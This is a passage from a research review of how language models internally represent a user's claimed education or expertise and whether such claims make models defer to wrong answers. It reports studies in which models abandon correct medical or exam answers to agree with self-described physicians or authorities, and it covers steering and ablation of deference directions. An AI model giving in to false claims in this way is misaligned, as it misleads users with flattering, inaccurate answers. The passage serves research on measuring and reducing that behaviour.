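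A shared estimate could produce this lopsided pattern. Suppose that "I went to university" raises one number in the activations by 3 and another by 1. The first number represents the sentence itself, and the second is the model's estimate of the user's education. In ordinary conversations, the second number still holds the estimate, but the first varies with whatever else the user has written. A probe trained on statements will rely mostly on the first number, because it changes more, and will do badly on conversations. A probe trained on conversations will learn to use the second number, so it will also work on statements.

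The statement probes could also score well without learning anything general. The test messages contained new tasks but the same four sentences per class as the training messages, so a score of 0.99 shows only that a probe can recognise sentences it has seen before. It might fail on a new wording of the same statement.

### Different labels and different text

The two sets of probes also learned from different labels, since the statement probes were trained on what users said and the conversation probes on the model's multiple-choice answers. On natural conversations, the researchers graded both sets against the model's answers, which favours the conversation probes. If those answers depend partly on things unrelated to the user, the conversation probes can learn those things but the statement probes can't. It would be fairer to ask the model the same multiple-choice questions after each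 statement and use its answers as labels throughout.

The statements also came in single short messages that began with "Hi!", while the natural data consisted of real chats and adversarial prompts. This difference in format could shift all the activations and leave a probe's cut-off in the wrong place, but that can't fully explain the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off and also fell to about 0.66.

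Unequal class sizes probably account for some of the fall in macro-F1. Llama answered "university" for 94% of the natural conversations. A probe that classifies 80% of each group correctly has a macro-F1 of 0.80 when the groups are equally large, but only 0.60 when 94% of users are in the university group, because most of its "school" labels are then wrong. Class sizes don't explain why the conversation probes did better on the same conversations.

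The paper gives no separate transfer score for education, which may not be typical of the 13 attributes. People often mention their schooling but rarely announce that they are hostile or have bad intentions, so statements about education may be closer to what the model has seen in real conversations. But the 6% of conversations that Llama classified as "school" may come largely from children, in which case a probe trained on them would partly detect age.

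In the same paper, the steering directions for four supposedly different attributes (good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner) nearly coincided, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The models may treat these as one property. But the adversarial prompts presumably supplied most of the ill-intentioned users, so all four directions may partly separate one dataset from the other. If a credential vector and a style vector had a cosine of 0.91, researchers would need to rule out a similar artefact before concluding that the two share a representation.

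### Different ways to claim expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of expertise instead of schooling. They wrote sentences in which users describe their own competence without naming a field, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The average activations for the expert sentences minus the average for the novice sentences gave an expertise vector e. A message's expertise score is the length of its last token's activations along that vector:

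E = ⟨h, e⟩ / |e|.

The researchers then took 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations and added a sentence stating the user's job. For nearly all occupations, the score was higher when the job matched the question than when the job was in an unrelated field. Stating a job therefore changes the score along a direction that the researchers found using sentences without job titles. The score also seems to depend on whether the job is relevant to the question, which makes it closer to expertise in Goldman's sense than to schooling.

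This study included education only as something users stated. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, but not in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, users who said they were college graduates scored higher than users who said they had never attended college. So in two of the three models, claims about competence, occupation and schooling all shift the representation along the same direction, at least to some extent.

A nurse's job title and a question about patients share a topic, so the score might respond to that match regardless of who the user is. The control from the Rolls-Royce comparison, here "My sister is a nurse", would show whether it does.

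Fuentes and Mueller compared statements about the user, but not writing styles. Style might matter too, because adding e to the activations raised the reading level of the model's answers, which the researchers calculated from sentence length, syllables and unfamiliar words. A direction linked to complex language in the answer might well also respond to complex language in the question. GPT-5 wrote the questions to suit people at different stages of their careers, so one could test this by removing any statement about the user and comparing the scores of questions that sound like a beginner's with those that sound like a veteran's.

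The same paper nearly compares claimed with demonstrated competence, but for job applicants instead of users. The models read 111 CVs for an IT position and decided whether to hire each candidate. Besides the vector from self-descriptions, the researchers computed one from the difference between CVs that suited a job and CVs that didn't. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones on the self-description vector, while the CV vector separated the two groups clearly. This might mean that the model represents a claim to be competent differently from a record of relevant work. However, the researchers had chosen the CV vector's layer and token position because adding the vector there made the model favour "Yes" on 20 of the IT prompts, so a clear separation was almost guaranteed.

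### When a statement and a stereotype disagree

If two cues move the same representation in opposite directions, a probe should show which one prevails. Some simulated users in *Reading Between the Prompts* gave conflicting cues, such as introducing themselves as men and then asking about clothing design, a stereotypically female hobby. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test education, and they built their 14,000 conversations from templates, so the sentences stayed much the same and mainly the food, drink, hobby or character trait changed.

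They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for users who said nothing about themselves. Applying these probes to conversations where users didn't state their identity tests whether a direction learned from statements also responds to implied cues. It clearly did for some groups. After conversations about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

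The two studies read the activations at different points, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the poor transfer that Holmov and colleagues found. Neplenbroek and colleagues used reading probes, so they ended every conversation with the same added sentence, which removes many differences in format. But that sentence also prompts the model to name a group, and a statement and a stereotype could lead to the same next word even if the model had stored them separately until then. The result is therefore good evidence that both cues can support the same conclusion about the user, but weaker evidence that they share a representation while the model answers an ordinary question.

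When the cues conflicted, the outcome depended on the model:

| Model | Which cue prevailed in the probe's reading |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Often the stereotype. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Usually the statement, with gender as the main exception |
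| OLMo 2 7B | Usually the statement, again with gender as the main exception |

The Gemma result needs some caution, because its probes became increasingly erratic even in neutral conversations where users had stated nothing.

The answers suggest that the models can also use a user's statement directly. When users asked for their own gender or race, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group, presumably because attention could retrieve the user's introduction. When the user's background was only indirectly relevant, as in a request for a story about themselves, Gemma named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. A credential might be both a fact that the model can look up and one input to a general estimate of the user.

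The researchers also tried to undo the effect of the stereotypes by steering with the probes' weights. When they steered towards the stated group, that group became the most likely continuation of the added sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Some of this effect is expected, because a reading probe's weights partly represent the next word. As they increased the strength, the answers eventually contained only the group's name.

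When users had stated nothing, steering towards the "no information" class failed to remove the influence of stereotypes. In answers to indirect questions, the models named the stereotyped group even more often. If stereotypes worked only by changing the same representation that a statement changes, resetting it should have cancelled their influence. However, the "no information" direction may have been a bad one for steering, as it comes from a contrast between introductions with and without personal details.

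### Adding two implied cues together

Yan and colleagues asked what happens inside a model when a conversation contains two implied cues. They combined race, gender and age, and did not include education. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched sets of conversations that kept the same topics and differed only in the cues, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers computed a contrast vector for each cue alone, v_A and v_B, and one for both together, v_AB, and then looked for the weights that best satisfy

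v_AB ≈ α v_A + β v_B.

Suppose one cue changes three numbers in the activations by (4, 0, 0), another changes them by (0, 3, 0), and both together change them by (3.4, 2.4, 1.5). The weighted sum of the first two changes that comes closest to the combined change uses weights of 0.85 and 0.80, and it leaves (0, 0, 1.5) unexplained. The paper's measure of fit is 1 minus the length of the unexplained part divided by the length of the combined change, which here is 1 − 1.5/4.42, or 0.66.

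The real results look much like this example. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. Across five models and all pairs of attributes, the average fit was 0.65 with both vectors and 0.44 with only one. In terms of squared length, two vectors explain roughly 87% of the combined change and one explains roughly 69%. A second vector can never make the fit worse, but this improvement is large enough to show that the two cues' vectors pointed in clearly different directions, as one would expect for race and gender.

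Researchers could do the same calculation for a stated credential and an expert writing style. If both cues moved only a shared estimate of expertise, their vectors would be nearly parallel, and adding the second vector would barely improve the fit.

Such a calculation on single messages would still be hard to interpret. When Yan and colleagues used vectors from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue, the average fit dropped to 0.095. Most of a contrast vector therefore reflects the details of its own conversation, such as a particular food or festival. The researchers say their design can't separate this content from a more abstract representation of the user's group. A style vector from one pair of metoprolol messages would likewise mostly reflect the words that changed, so the vectors need to be averaged over many questions.

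In the recommended films, the combined change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. This may have a simpler explanation than a shared representation, because almost any edit to a conversation changes a few recommendations. Suppose an arbitrary edit moves the list by 0.1 and each cue adds another 0.1. Each cue alone then produces a change of 0.2, and both together produce 0.3. The separate changes sum to 0.4, which counts the effect of an arbitrary edit twice, so the combined change falls 25% short even though the cues don't interact. The shortfall could also arise because a list of five films has limited room for two sets of associations.

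### The same user, signalled in different ways

Some larger studies compare only the models' answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's gender, race or age in six ways, but did not study education. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or by language models. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice.

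The answers under any two cues had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.96, but most of that probably comes from the questions. If nearly every model recommends a doctor for one symptom and not for another, the answers will correlate highly whatever the cue. Differences between groups of users are a better test of whether the cues are interchangeable. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the system prompt led to significant differences in one, real conversations in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. Another cue produced exactly the same pattern as real conversations in only two of those nine combinations.

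Weeber and colleagues infer that models don't directly connect a conversation history, or even a name, to their internal representation of an explicit description. Their data fit this inference but can't establish it, because they did not examine activations. A statement might instead move the same representation much further than a conversation does. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. "I am a cardiologist" could then change an answer more than cardiology jargon does, even if both produced the same estimate of expertise.

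In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) controlled for the questions by subtracting each model's answer without any cue. They studied race and gender, not education, with 14.8 million prompts. Among cues that a user was Black, the changes caused by names and by explicit labels had an average correlation of 0.84. The changes caused by rewriting the question in African American Language, the cue most similar to a writing style, had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those caused by the other cues. The kind of cue mattered more than the group. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled Black and white users, but 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled users of one race.

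Stating an identity and writing in a style associated with it can even have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the instruction was in African American Language.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to name the user's race. Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but less than 15% of the time from the dialect. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from the dialect, yet the dialect changed its answers more than the other models' answers. The text's reading level also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, separately from the race that the model named. Writing style can therefore change a model's answer even when the model can't identify the user's race, though its activations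 might still contain an estimate of it.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics after real conversations. The answers differed least between groups defined by education or political leaning. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered more. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by about $1,680 on average when they had discussed different topics, whether or not they belonged to the same group, and by about $1,500 when they had discussed the same topic.

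Whatever small differences there are between users with more and less schooling could therefore come from the topics they choose.

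## Do models defer more to users who claim expertise?

To test whether claimed expertise makes a model more deferential, researchers have users who claim different levels of expertise assert the same wrong answer, then count how often the model agrees. This doesn't require knowing how the model represents expertise. The results so far conflict. The claimed level made almost no difference in a test of seven small models, but in a much larger medical experiment, models deferred to physicians nearly twice as often as to laypeople.

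### Beginners and authorities with the same wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested this on small models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Before each question they placed a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", always choosing one of the three wrong options at random. In some prompts the user also claimed to be a beginning, intermediate or advanced student of the subject.

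When the user gave only an opinion, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates overstate deference somewhat, because a model that ignored the user and guessed at random would still agree 25% of the time.

The researchers report that the user's level of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points within any model, but their appendix shows larger gaps of 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 7.2 for Pythia. They also include a second version of the test, in which the opinion and the expertise belong to someone other than the user.

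| Model | User is a beginner | User is advanced | Change | Third party is a beginner | Third party is advanced | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | −3.5 | 23.5% | 34.1% | +10.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | −2.9 | 23.9% | 35.3% | +11.4 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 | 39.5% | 45.5% | +5.9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 0.0 | 51.4% | 60.6% | +9.2 |
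| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | −0.7 | 43.1% | 42.7% | −0.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | +7.2 | 45.8% | 47.9% | +2.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | −3.0 | 77.0% | 70.6% | −6.4 |

Only Pythia agreed noticeably more with advanced users than with beginners. Three models agreed with them about three points less.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. GPT-4o supplied the role names and descriptions, and a script combined them at random, which produced sentences few real users would write, such as "As a Capable in Econometrics, I continuously improve my skills". A prompt that opens with "As an Expert in Abstract Algebra" also resembles a common way of telling a model to act as an expert, which might make the model answer more carefully and agree less.

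### Is expertise missing from the activations?

Wang and colleagues instead propose that the models don't encode the user's expertise at all. They averaged the activations from layer 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, its last layer, for each kind of prompt. The averages for the three expertise levels pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.903 between beginner and advanced, 0.934 between beginner and intermediate, and 0.997 between intermediate and advanced. The average for prompts with only an opinion pointed in almost the opposite direction, with cosines between −0.955 and −0.998.

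The researchers had first simplified the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces thousands of numbers with the few combinations that vary most. This can discard exactly the information in question. Suppose the activations had three numbers:

- The first is −3 if the user gives only an opinion and 1 if there is any self-description.
- The second ranges from −2 to 2 depending on the exam subject.
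- The third is −0.5 for beginners, 0 for intermediates and 0.5 for advanced users.

A two-dimensional PCA drops the third number because it varies least, even though it identifies every user's level. All three levels then average (1, 0) and the bare opinion averages (−3, 0), so the cosine is exactly 1 between any two levels and exactly −1 between any level and the bare opinion.

The published cosines, which correspond to angles of about 4, 21 and 25 degrees, look like the result of such a projection. The two smaller angles add up to the largest, which happens only when all three vectors lie in one plane. The intermediate users also fall between the other two groups, as expected if the model represents expertise on a scale, although they would fall there by chance one time in three.

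Using the last layer is also a problem. That layer mainly produces the next token, here one of four letters, so information about the user that doesn't affect the letter need not still be present. Probes have detected users' education in earlier layers of several chat models, and Fuentes and Mueller found a direction in Llama-3-8B that responds to claims of competence, job titles and schooling.

Even similar directions can have different effects. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) computed one direction from prompts in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer and another from prompts in which a self-described expert user did. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.90 to 0.99, almost the same range as for the three expertise levels. But removing the source direction from Qwen3.5-27B reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and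 with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42.

A flat agreement rate may therefore mean that the model registers the user's level without this affecting how often it agrees. The third-party results favour this explanation. Wang and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions to be about someone else, as in "A researcher in quantum computing", followed by what "they believe". In the four models tuned to follow instructions, agreement then rose by 6 to 11 points from beginner to advanced. Those models must register the description to respond to it, and they probably still do when the sentence begins with "As a researcher in quantum computing, I".

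The models don't seem to weigh a user's opinion by the user's expertise. Whether an opinion came from the user also mattered more than whether it came from an expert, since all four models agreed more often with a user who claimed to be a beginner than with an advanced third party.

Researchers could test directly whether the models represent the user's level by training a probe at every layer to tell beginners from advanced users. Removing the direction each probe finds would then test whether the models use that information.

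### When the expert is someone else

Effects are much larger when the prompt names a recognisable profession, though in most of these experiments the expert is again not the user. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question came with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B", and each field had four ranks of endorser.

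On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, by 3 for a third-year student, by 9 for a chief resident and by 36 for a board-certified physician. On law exams, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell by 15 points when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong answer and by 40 when a senior legal counsel did.

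Qwen-2.5-14B became 18 points more accurate on the medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, so adding any hint probably changed how it handled the format. But the gain shrank as the endorser's rank rose, and when a physician endorsed the wrong answer, the model was 6 points less accurate than with no endorsement.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with the same medical ranks as Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of results are easy to compare. On questions the model had answered correctly by itself, a wrong hint from a physician cut accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student hardly changed it.

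They then used the *logit lens*, a method that converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. With a physician's hint, the wrong letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 of 32 and stayed ahead, which never happened with hints from the lower ranks. In the other experiment, a user's wrong opinion began to dominate in the same model at a similar depth, around layer 19. So by the middle of the network, Llama-3.1-8B can distinguish a physician from a student, and the difference affects its answer.

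Another difference between the two experiments is that Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Placement could therefore explain some difference in the overall level of agreement, but not the gap between the physician and the first-year student, whose hints both came after the question.

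An expert's opinion may matter more when the model is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models the same question 50 or 100 times and computing the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of runs in which the model gave a particular answer. If a model always gives the same answer, H is 0. If four answers come up in 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of runs, H is about 1.02 bits.

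The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option and asked each model to choose between that option and its first answer. On economics questions, the models switched 10% of the time on average when H had been 0 and 38% of the time when H had been higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7% and 77%.

Guo and colleagues phrased the suggestion neutrally, as the user's own belief, or as the view of experts such as "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists". Models generally switched answers most often when the suggestion was attributed to experts. This attribution increased switching in Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B even when the model had been certain, but in GPT-5.4 only when it had been unsure. Guo and colleagues describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the user in these prompts only reports what an expert thinks. A model could reasonably trust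 the attending physician's view but doubt a user who claims to be a physician.

### Physicians, nurses and laypeople

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how a user's own claimed credential affects deference. The researchers wrote a plausible false claim for each of 500 health questions, and a licensed physician checked the claims. Users introduced themselves as a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The experiment also varied the evidence they cited, the timing of the claim and the model's access to the correct answer, for a total of 1.2 million trials on five open models.

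In half of the trials, the model answered the question first and the user then objected. The researchers kept only the cases in which the first answer was correct, and counted how often the model abandoned it for the false claim:

| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
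| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.4% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 20.8% |
| All five | 5.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Every model gave in to physicians more often than to laypeople. Ping and colleagues estimate that the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for physicians, while the overall rates, 9.0% for physicians and 5.1% for laypeople, imply an odds ratio of about 1.9. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares roles on the same question and the same chat model. The overall rates combine questions on which models rarely give in with questions on which they often do, which makes the effect look smaller.

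However, medical students got more deference than nurses overall, and more than physicians in two models. If the models deferred only according to how much they estimated each user knew about medicine, physicians should have got more deference than students. The wording of the sentences that introduced each role may also have affected deference. The physician's began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", which expresses confidence as well as stating a credential.

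Confidence can have a large effect by itself. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, told eight models, including GPT-4o, that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. Experienced physicians misled the models more than inexperienced ones, but it mattered even more whether the physicians had "ruled out" the answer or only thought it might be wrong.

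Credentials also worked differently from citations in the experiment by Ping and colleagues. The physician's credential increased deference whether users made the false claim in their first message or after the model had answered. Citing invented clinical guidelines raised the rate at which models gave in from 2.0% to 3.1% when the claim came in the first message, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came after an answer. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning, and more of that reasoning went to assessing the user's claim and sources when these came after an answer. Unlike a job title alone, a fake guideline gives a model something specific to check.

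Models can also defer to users who claim no credentials. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models acting as clinicians while a patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of cases, but this rate doesn't capture all the harm. When the patient's idea was close to the truth, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to one that neither it nor the patient had proposed.

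Some recent models hardly respond to self-declared experts at all. The expert users in the Kumar and Chopra study wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by a wrong answer to a trivia question. The table shows how much this changed the rate of wrong answers, compared with attributing the same answer to a "verified source":

| Model | Expert user | Verified source |
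| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +20.8 points | +79.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | +15.2 | +78.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | +0.8 | +79.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.1 | +34.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −1.4 | −0.1 |

No users in the experiment gave the opinion without the credential, so it can't show how much "domain expert" contributed to the 20.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B. This hardly matters for the last three models, since the opinion and credential together had almost no effect. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 still defer to authority, but only when the authority isn't the user. Training against sycophancy might explain this, since it mostly targets agreement with users.

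### How much should a credential count?

Ignoring every expert would also be a mistake, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.1, and C and D 0.05 each. The user says the answer is B.

If the user is an expert who gets 90% of such questions right, the chance that they would say B is 0.9 if B is correct. If B is wrong, it is about 0.033, assuming that their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. The probability of B should therefore become

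(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.033) = 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75.

If the user is a novice who gets 40% right, the two chances are 0.4 and 0.2, and the result is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18.

The model should switch to B for the expert and keep A for the novice. The two answers are equally likely when the user's reliability is 8/11, or about 73%. A model that defers equally to both users responds wrongly to at least one of them, even if its overall rate of deference looks reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 49% of the self-described beginners, about as often as with the advanced users, which is worrying by this standard.

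The expert's advantage shrinks quickly as the model becomes more certain. If the model had started with 0.98 for A and 0.01 for B, the same expert would raise B only to about 0.21. GPT-5.4 switched more often in response to outside experts only when it was unsure, which is closer to this ideal than the behaviour of models that also deferred when they were certain.

Nobody checks a credential typed into a chat, so suppose that half of the users who claim to be experts are right 90% of the time and the other half are novices who are right 40% of the time. Users who make this claim are then right 65% of the time on average, and the model should raise the probability of B from 0.1 to only 0.38. Naming an unlikely answer also counts against the claim to be an expert, as it did for the cardiologist who was wrong about metoprolol. Here it lowers the probability that the user is an expert from 50%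 to 35%.

Models can also trust a novice too little. In tests by Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the correct answer, as if the endorsement were evidence against that answer. On a question with four options, that would make sense only if the student were right less than 25% of the time, and real medical students presumably do better than random guessing.

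Experiments in which the user is always wrong can't detect when a model defers too little, because a model that ignores everyone gets a perfect score. Testing whether a model weighs expertise sensibly requires users who are right about as often as their credentials suggest, and an estimate of the model's confidence before the user gives an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues came closest to this by stating a source's record in the prompt, as in "This source has been correct on 90% of previous questions". The four frontier models they tested followed a wrong suggestion more often as the stated accuracy rose, so these models can take reliability into account when the prompt states it. The researchers use Bayes' rule only as a standard for how much deference is warranted, and don't claim that models compute it.

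They also checked whether models defer in order to please the user. When some prompts told the model that only an independent grader would see its answer, the user's false belief influenced the answer about as much as when the user would see it. If models mainly treat a user's claim as information, it should in principle be possible to train them to weigh it by the user's expertise. Telling them to be less sycophantic is not selective enough, because system prompts that warned only about agreeing with the user also made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

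## Does steering the model's estimate of its user change how readily it defers?

When a model agrees more often with a user who claims to be a physician, its internal estimate of that user may not be the cause, because attention can retrieve the word "physician" from the text. Steering can show whether the estimate affects agreement, since it changes the activations without changing the text.

The only direct test for education seems to be a blog post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, which found a large effect in Llama-2-Chat-13B on grade-school maths problems. No research paper appears to have steered a model's estimate of its user's education or expertise and then measured agreement with wrong claims. Llama-2-Chat-13B dates from 2023, and a model of that generation may have low confidence in a maths answer even when it is correct. Guo and colleagues found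 that models defer more readily when their confidence is low.

Several other experiments steered something close to expertise, such as the assumption that the user knows more than the model.

### Steering the assumption that the user knows more

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models so often tell people they did nothing wrong because the models assume users want reassurance. To test this, they had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. Two of these bear directly on deference: that the user is right, and that the user has more information about the situation than the model does.

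The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the prompt's tokens. They added the probes' weights to the activations at nine strengths, from −4 to 4. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being vague, and accepting a doubtful premise.

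Strengthening the model's assumptions that "the user is right" or "the user is seeking validation", among others, made its replies more validating and vaguer. For nearly all of these probes, the rank correlation between steering strength and validation was above 0.89. A high rank correlation doesn't mean the effect was large, since a rating that rose steadily from 2.0 to 2.1 would have a correlation of 1. Acceptance of doubtful premises, the kind of social sycophancy most like agreeing with a false claim, changed only a little.

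Steering had weaker and noisier effects on how readily the model accepted wrong facts. Cheng and colleagues used trivia questions in which the user suggests an answer, and questions from cancer patients and their families that contain a false belief about the disease. The cancer questions are the closest match to our metoprolol messages. Only two of the nine assumptions, including the assumption that the user has more information, significantly affected answers to the cancer questions, and the effects were small.

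On the trivia questions, strengthening that same assumption in the 70B model lowered its accuracy even when the user suggested no answer. An experimenter who counted only agreement with wrong answers could easily mistake this drop for deference.

These weak results don't rule out a larger effect of expertise. When a user complained that their boyfriend had deleted all his photos of them, GPT-4o scored the user's information advantage at 0.7 because the user had firsthand knowledge of what happened. That kind of knowledge is no reason to trust someone about trivia or cancer. Steering with a direction for "this user is an oncologist" might have a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues also note that steering can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks, and that there were some errors in their automatic scoring of the trivia answers.

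The probes also may not have learned Llama's own assumptions about the user. Many used Llama's activations to predict scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had given. Such a probe might learn which messages Gemini would rate as validation-seeking, even if Llama assumed nothing about the user. The probes worked best when Llama-70B had supplied the scores, but the researchers acknowledge that the directions may capture related features of the language rather than assumptions about the user.

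*Social Priors* (2026) retested the link between assumptions and sycophancy on 300 requests for advice, using an ordinary model and four variants with different pictures of AI users, such as prosocial or antisocial ones. In the ordinary model, the relevant assumption correlated at 0.31 with how much the reply validated the user, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the variants and disappeared in the antisocial one. In that variant, the belief that the user was right predicted validation better, with a correlation of 0.35. These are correlations between two things the model wrote, so they are weaker evidence than steering.

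### Vectors built from experts

Kumar and Chopra's "user" direction comes closer to representing expertise, because they computed it from prompts with self-described experts. Removing it made Qwen3.5-27B agree much less with such users. Removing a direction for the model's usual assistant persona changed agreement by less than half a point, so the drop didn't come just from disturbing the activations.

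The user direction combines a suggested answer, a credential and a confident tone. If it mostly represents the presence of a suggested answer, removing it would make the model agree less with anyone, expert or not.

Kumar and Chopra have a second method that could solve this. They wanted to change who seemed to endorse an answer while keeping the endorsement itself. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the endorsement, once for a verified source and once for an expert user, and subtracted the neutral average from each. Calling the results s and u, they computed

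m = (s + u) / 2,

d = (s − u) − (the part of s − u that lies along m).

The vector m represents what the two endorsements share, and d represents how they differ. In all three models tested, adding d to prompts with an expert user made the wrong answer more likely relative to the correct one, and subtracting d from prompts with a verified source made the wrong answer less likely.

The same calculation would work for two users who make the same claim, one as an expert and one as a beginner. Suppose the expert's message changes two numbers in the activations by (5, 2) and the beginner's changes them by (5, 0). The shared 5 represents the fact that somebody suggested an answer, and subtracting one change from the other cancels it, leaving (0, 2). Removing the part of this difference that lies along the average, (5, 1), leaves about (−0.4, 1.9), which is almost entirely about expertise. If adding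 this last vector made a model agree more with a beginner, the suggestion couldn't be the explanation.

Mammen and colleagues built a vector for expert writing from style alone. They took about 30 questions in each of three fields and wrote a correct answer to each in four styles, without naming the supposed writer. In the science questions, the styles ranged from a high-schooler's to a professor's, and the contrast between those two gave the vector. When they subtracted it while the model read a wrong answer endorsed by someone with an expert title, the model's performance improved.

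This is the best evidence so far that style and credentials have something in common inside a model, since a vector derived from style changed how the model responded to credentials. But there are simpler explanations. The expert style was also more confident and authoritative, so the vector may represent confidence. Subtracting it might also make the model less responsive to anyone's hint, which one could test by checking whether a first-year student's hints lose as much influence as a physician's. Also, neither cue was about the user, because the expert in these prompts was a third party and the style was that of an answer.

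A related attempt with physicians' hints was less successful. According to Kumar and Chopra, Joswin and colleagues found that copying the change in activations on a particular question reproduced many of the wrong answers, but a direction averaged over many questions had little effect. The change on one question presumably includes which letter the physician suggested, and averaging cancels that out. The averaged direction apparently did not capture a general representation of authority that could sway the model.

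### Does sycophancy have a direction of its own?

Researchers have also studied directions in a model's activations that correspond to deferring to the user. If one of these overlapped with a direction for the user's education, that would suggest a way the model's estimate of education could affect how readily it defers.

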